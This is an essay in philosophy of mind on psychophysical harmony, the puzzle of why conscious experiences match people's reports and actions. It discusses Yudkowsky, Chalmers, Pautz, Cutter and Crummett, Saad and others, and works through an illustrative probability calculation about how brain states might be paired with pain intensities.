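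Yudkowsky also argues from simplicity. Each unexplained coincidence makes a theory less probable, and Chalmers's theory has one mystery about why consciousness exists and another about why people talk about it correctly. Descartes's theory needs only a soul, because the soul makes people talk about the soul. Yudkowsky doesn't accept Descartes's theory, but he understands why someone would. He compares Chalmers's view to saying that fires release a substance called phlogiston, that phlogiston has no effects, and that something else must therefore explain why fires melt snow.

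Yudkowsky, who thinks about how to design AI, adds a test. A machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would repair any part it found storing false statements. If it inspected the outer Chalmers, it would find a closed system producing sentences about an inner core, with nothing connecting those sentences to the core, so it would have no reason to believe them.

Acquaintance may let Chalmers know that he is conscious, but Yudkowsky's argument shows that it does not explain why what he types matches what he knows. "Deranged" seems too strong a word for the outer Chalmers, though, since Chalmers's machine that "just sees" a red tricycle would talk in much the same way for ordinary reasons. The outer Chalmers is more like the columnist who describes each morning's *Telegraph* without ever having seen a copy. His columns have ordinary causes, but the *Telegraph* is not one of them. Yudkowsky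 also treats the belief that zombies are possible as equivalent to epiphenomenalism, although interactionists can hold it too.

### The coincidence argument

Chalmers quoted Yudkowsky's attack in his 2018 paper on the meta-problem and admitted that neither realists nor illusionists have a truly satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity. Once we can explain people's conviction that consciousness exists without assuming that it does, Chalmers wrote, the truth of the conviction "seems somewhat miraculous". He thought the same criticism applied, less strongly, to most views on which experience has effects. Earlier in the paper he had set it out as an argument for illusionism, in which "intuitions" are our dispositions to judge and say things about consciousness:

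1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, and the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
3. Their correctness is not a coincidence.
4. So our intuitions about consciousness are not correct.

Chalmers answers the debunking argument, which concerns whether our beliefs are justified, partly by appealing to acquaintance. Acquaintance does not help with the coincidence argument, because that argument concerns whether the things we are disposed to say are true.

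Chalmers repeats the comparison with tables from his reply to the debunking argument. It is no coincidence that our beliefs about tables are true, because tables cause them, and those who think experience causes our intuitions can say the same of those intuitions. Epiphenomenalists cannot, but they can say that psychophysical laws link experiences to the brain processes that produce the intuitions, so the intuitions are bound to be correct.

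Chalmers is not fully satisfied with either answer. If the laws explain why our intuitions about consciousness are correct, it seems lucky that we have those laws. Perhaps every belief that depends on laws of nature involves some such luck. But the structure of the brain's processes seems to explain nearly everything about these intuitions, so it seems lucky that consciousness is present as well. He thinks a strong enough version of Mørch's view, that only experience could have the effects it has, might remove the luck.

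### What has to match

Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that the match between experience and report is lucky simply because the same brain processes could occur without consciousness. He supposes that experiences are identical with certain carbon-based brain states. Silicon creatures could then run the same computations and make the same reports, but strictly speaking they would have only what Pautz calls "ersatz-experiences". On this theory our reports could have occurred without consciousness, yet it is no miracle that we are made of carbon.

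Pautz thinks the problem depends on three assumptions: that experiences are distinct from physical states, that the physical world is causally closed, and that experiences by their nature give us reasons, as pain gives us a reason to want it to stop. Anyone who accepts all three has to explain why people's behaviour fits the reasons their experiences give them, a fit Pautz calls *normative harmony*. Different laws linking physical states to experiences might have given everyone a single unchanging sensation, like that of floating in a lukewarm pool, and people would still have driven cars and praised sunsets. Or oranges might have tasted of rotten flesh, and people would still have eaten them eagerly and called them delicious. This restates James's puzzle about sugar and burns in terms of reasons instead of survival.

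In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett add *semantic harmony*, the match between our reports and the experiences they describe. They use "psychophysical harmony" for normative and semantic harmony together. If reasons don't exist, normative harmony doesn't either, but semantic harmony would remain, because a report can be true even if nothing justifies it.

Robinson answered the worry about knowledge by saying that a report and an experience have a common cause. Cutter and Crummett use two imaginary machines that make sounds and print words to show why this does not remove the coincidence. The first always crunches before it prints HIGH and buzzes softly before it prints LOUD. The second makes a high-pitched noise before it prints HIGH and a loud noise before it prints LOUD. A common mechanism inside the first machine fully explains why certain sounds go with certain words. In the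 second, it explains why the sounds and words occur together, but not why the words *describe* the sounds. Our reports are like the second machine's words because they describe the experiences they occur with, and a common cause does not explain why they do.

They grant that the way words get their meanings makes the match less of a coincidence, as Robinson's account of how a child learns "red" suggests. But if the laws linking brain states to experiences had rearranged our colours and pains, people would often be wrong when they said that red is more like orange than like green, or that one pain is worse than another.

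The philosopher Philip Goff pointed out in 2018 that if thoughts are made of experience, they must match our actions as well as our reports. Someone who walks to the fridge and takes out a beer usually has the conscious thought that there is beer in the fridge, not a thought about the weather. Epiphenomenalists who accept Yetter-Chappell's version of dualism have to explain this match too, because it treats beliefs and desires as conscious states with no physical effects.

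### One pairing in 24

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a person can be in one of four brain states connected with pain, and there are four intensities of pain. State A makes the person say "this is the mildest of the four". B produces "the second mildest", C "the second worst" and D "the worst". The psychophysical laws give each state a different intensity. If every way of doing this is equally likely, any of the four intensities could go with A, any of the remaining three with B, and so on, which makes

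4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24

possible pairings. Only one makes all four reports true. Six make exactly two reports true, eight make one true and nine make none true. The person behaves in the same way under all 24. With ten states and ten intensities, the number of pairings rises to 3,628,800, and still only one is entirely right.

This assumes that every pairing is equally likely, but nobody has watched the laws of nature come out of a hat. Perhaps simple laws are more probable than complicated ones. Suppose that brain activity increases from A to D. One simple law would make pain increase with activity, and another would make it decrease. If we give each of these a probability of one quarter and spread the remaining half evenly over all 24 pairings, the chance that every report is true becomes

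1/4 + (1/2 × 1/24) = 13/48

or about 27 per cent. With ten states it is still about 25 per cent, because a law that makes pain increase with activity fits ten reports as easily as four.

An epiphenomenalist who expects nature to prefer simple laws can therefore remove most of the improbability. This is one way to develop the suggestion by Chalmers (2002) that our laws might be the natural ones to expect. But the answer depends on which laws count as simple. Cutter and Crummett note that a law giving every physical state the same buzzing noise would be simpler than one that tells brain states apart. If such a law shares the first half of the probability equally with the other two, the chances fall again:

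| Assumption | Four states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Every pairing equally likely | about 4% | 1 in 3,628,800 |
| Half the probability on the increasing and decreasing laws | about 27% | about 25% |
| Half the probability on the increasing, decreasing and constant laws | about 19% | about 17% |

The reply also assumes that the law ties intensity to the same brain feature that produces the reports. If intensity depended on some other feature, such as the temperature of the cortex, the law could be very simple and the reports still mostly wrong. Cutter and Crummett would have expected basic laws to deal with particles, not large patterns of neurons, and they think experiences that mirrored the brain's microscopic structure would be chaotic. As with Klein's ranking of pains, simplicity does not explain why the feelings are painful rather than pleasant.

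### Physicalists and Russellian monists

Some physicalists hold that experiences are distinct from brain states but that the brain states fix them with absolute necessity, so no possible world contains the brain states without the experiences. Pautz argues that these physicalists still need the same list of pairings between brain states and experiences as the dualist, and that calling the list necessary does not explain why every pairing on it fits people's behaviour.

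Pautz thinks physicalists who *identify* experiences with brain states can avoid positing a coincidence, but only by denying that pain, by its very nature, gives anyone a reason to avoid it. On their view, a bad sensation is roughly one that people are disposed to avoid, so it's no surprise that people avoid bad sensations. Pautz finds this view impossible to believe because he thinks it obvious that some experiences are bad in themselves.

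Cutter and Crummett are less generous. They think the match should surprise these physicalists about as much as it surprises dualists. Like Robinson in his discussion of James, they stress that, for all we knew beforehand, the identity could have turned out differently, and pain might have been a state that attracts people. They see no reason to have expected the fitting identity more than an unfitting one.

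A physicalist could reply that an unpleasant feeling that attracts people was never a serious possibility, because wanting it to stop is part of what we mean by "pain". This reply works for a functionalist such as Shoemaker, but physicalists who grant that a mismatch is conceivable cannot use it.

Russellian monists face the problem too, because most of them like their view partly because it allows zombies and swapped colours to be possible. If these are possible, matter could have had countless other inner natures, and Pautz points out that most of those natures would have given us boring or jumbled experiences, or none at all. In a passage that Cutter and Crummett quote, he asks why we won the "experiential lottery".

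Cutter and Crummett also apply the argument to interactionism, and this weakens Yudkowsky's claim that Descartes's theory is simpler. Suppose the second machine's sounds influenced the words it printed. High notes might have pushed the text towards the end of the alphabet, and loud ones might have made the words longer. Very few of the possible influences would have made the words describe the sounds. An ache could likewise influence speech without making anyone say "ache". Cutter and Crummett think Mørch's phenomenal powers would not solve this problem either. Perhaps pain must make a person *try* to avoid it, but they can conceive of pain that puts out a candle on the other side of the world.

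Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, concludes that the match is not a special objection to epiphenomenalism. Epiphenomenalists, like everyone else, can say that the laws produce the match, but everyone then has to explain why the laws are like that. He seems to be right, except about views on which no mismatch is conceivable.

### A designer

Cutter and Crummett's own explanation is that God arranged the match. A good and powerful creator would have reason to want creatures whose feelings make sense of their actions, while a universe without a purpose would not be expected to contain them. They give an example with made-up numbers. Someone starts out thinking atheism ten times as probable as theism, and takes harmony to be fifty times as likely if theism is true. Then

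1/10 × 50 = 5

so this person should now think theism five times as probable as atheism.

Cutter and Crummett call fifty a very conservative figure, but it depends on how likely harmony is without God. On the last assumption in the table, all four reports are true about 19 per cent of the time with no designer. Even if God made their truth certain, it would be only a little over five times as likely, so the same person would end up thinking theism at best about half as probable as atheism. Harmony in actual lives involves far more than four pains, so 19 per cent is probably too high, but nobody knows by how much.

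Pautz asks why, if we infer a God who loves harmony, we should not also infer a God who loves cheese from all the cheese in the world, or one who loves suffering from all the suffering. Cutter and Crummett reply that an all-knowing being would know what is worth producing and would plausibly be moved to produce it, and that no similar argument supports a special fondness for cheese. This reply answers the cheese objection better than the suffering objection, because a designer who chose the laws of experience could have made every pain half as bad while keeping them in the same order.

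They also argue that their case is harder to answer than the argument from the constants of physics, which seem to lie in the narrow ranges that allow life. If there are countless universes with different constants, some will allow life, and observers can only find themselves in one of those. But observers could also exist in a universe where pleasure and pain were swapped, so the existence of many universes would not explain why we live in a harmonious one.

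Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) is the most detailed published criticism. It accuses the argument's defenders of neglecting or playing down the views that avoid it. One of its objections concerns people's "disharmonious doubles", physical duplicates whose experiences do not fit what they say. When a double says that an orange tastes delicious, the statement must be true, a lie or a mistake. If it is true, there is no mismatch. If it is a lie, the double must intend to deceive, but nothing in the double's brain supports that. If it is a mistake, people can be completely wrong about what they are tasting. The last answer seems right, though dualists who rely on the certainty of experience will not like it. Yetter-Chappell accepts something close to it when she says that under different laws she would think that pain is good.

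Naturalism Next also argues that our world is much less harmonious than the argument assumes. Possible examples are an addict who craves a drug but no longer enjoys it, and pain that lasts for years after an injury has healed. Such cases count against a designer who cares about harmony, but the puzzle remains because the fit is still far better than a random pairing would produce.

The most damaging objection is what Naturalism Next calls the revenge problem. God's actions would have to suit God's thoughts, and this harmony seems to need explaining as much as ours does. Believers can answer that God exists necessarily or is perfectly simple, and the critique considers both replies. But Cutter and Crummett do not let physicalists avoid explaining our harmony by calling the link between brain and experience necessary, so they cannot easily rely on necessity themselves. They have to rely on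 simplicity instead, and people disagree a great deal about how simple a perfect mind would be.

### Laws with a purpose and a world full of minds

In 2019 Saad suggested that, by a basic law, each experience causes the physical state that is the most appropriate response to it, within certain limits. Pain would make people withdraw because it gives them a reason to withdraw. This requires experience to move matter in ways that physics alone would not predict. Cutter and Crummett describe a version that an epiphenomenalist could accept, in which each brain state produces whichever experience best fits the behaviour that state causes.

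The epiphenomenalist version needs only one law to give the right pairing in every case, and no other proposal consistent with causal closure does this. But no other known basic law refers to reasons, and by 2022 Saad himself thought the proposal only postponed the question. A vast number of possible laws would not have produced harmony, so we can still ask why the world has one that does. He thinks the obvious answer is that a designer would favour such a law, which leads back to the previous proposal.

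Saad now argues that harmony is evidence for panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. He compares it with a lottery. If Winslow wins with the only ticket sold, his win needs explaining. If millions of people bought tickets and nearly all of them lost, it doesn't. Similarly, if particles, rocks or stars have experiences, most of those experiences probably don't fit anything these things do. Our harmonious minds would be a few among an enormous number, most of them disharmonious. Saad suggests that rocks, organisms, stars and so on may each have their own simple law. A small but not negligible share of simple laws would produce harmony, so it would not be strange if one of these did.

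Saad says that this does not explain our harmony but makes it less urgent to explain. One objection is that *Winslow's* chance of winning does not depend on how many other tickets the lottery sold. His win is no evidence that it sold many, and by the same reasoning our harmony is no evidence that rocks have minds. Saad answers that we can be sure the number of tickets makes no difference to Winslow because we know how lotteries work. We don't know how minds and laws came together, so critics would have to show that the two cases are alike. This reply is fair but leaves the matter undecided. Saad's proposal also requires people who were puzzled by one coincidence to believe in a vast number of pointless experiences that nobody could ever detect.

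Gómez-Torrente makes a similar argument, supposing that all possible worlds, or at least a large and varied class of them, really exist. A mind that takes science and philosophy seriously must think that its experiences are fairly complete and mostly accurate, because otherwise it could not trust its own empirical reasoning. It must therefore *seem* to such a mind that its laws are harmonious, so it is no surprise that ours seem so to us. Most people will find it hard to accept that so many worlds are real. Gómez-Torrente also explains only the appearance of harmony, which he says is all a dualist needs. Someone who wanted to know why their toothache really is as they describe it may feel that he has not answered their question.

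### Accepting the luck

An epiphenomenalist may say that experiences and reports had to be paired in some way, and that they happen to match. Unlikely things happen all the time; for example, whichever number wins a lottery was unlikely to win.

Saad answers that some unlikely events call for an explanation and others do not. A monkey hitting keys at random is as likely to type a sonnet as any particular string of gibberish of the same length. The gibberish needs no special explanation, but anyone who found the sonnet would suspect that it wasn't typed by chance. Harmony seems more like the sonnet, because the laws produce the pairings that make our words true.

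The comparison with monkeys at typewriters is limited because we know how often chance would produce a sonnet, but we have only one universe and have never observed a process that selects psychophysical laws. An epiphenomenalist can reasonably doubt that different possible laws had any chances of holding. That is a reason to distrust exact figures such as one in 24, but it doesn't make the pattern less striking. Pautz calls the problem "deeply troubling" and has no good solution to it.

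### Why the laws apply to anything

All these proposals assume that the laws give *some* experience to the brains that exist. Cutter and Saad (2024), in *The problem of nomological harmony*, had asked a similar question about the laws of nature in general, namely why they fit what exists. Applying our universe's laws to its present state produces a further state, and so on. But a universe could contain only a single uncharged particle and have only one law, which governs what happens when two charged particles meet. The law would not apply to anything, so the universe would never get beyond its first moment.

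Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks the same question about consciousness. Why do the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe in a way that results in any experience? A law might attach pain to a pattern of activity that no brain ever produces. If all the laws were like this, nobody would ever feel anything. The calculation with four brain states left out such possibilities because it assumed that the laws applied to all four.

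Schmid thinks the solutions proposed for the two older problems carry over to this one, but that several of them face new difficulties. Cutter and Saad discuss a designer, higher laws that favour what is good, many universes, causal powers that things have by nature, and the view associated with Hume that laws only summarise what happens. This last view helps in one way, because if the psychophysical laws summarise which experiences go with which brain states, they cannot fail to apply to those brains. But it does not explain why there are any experiences to summarise, or why they suit the reports.
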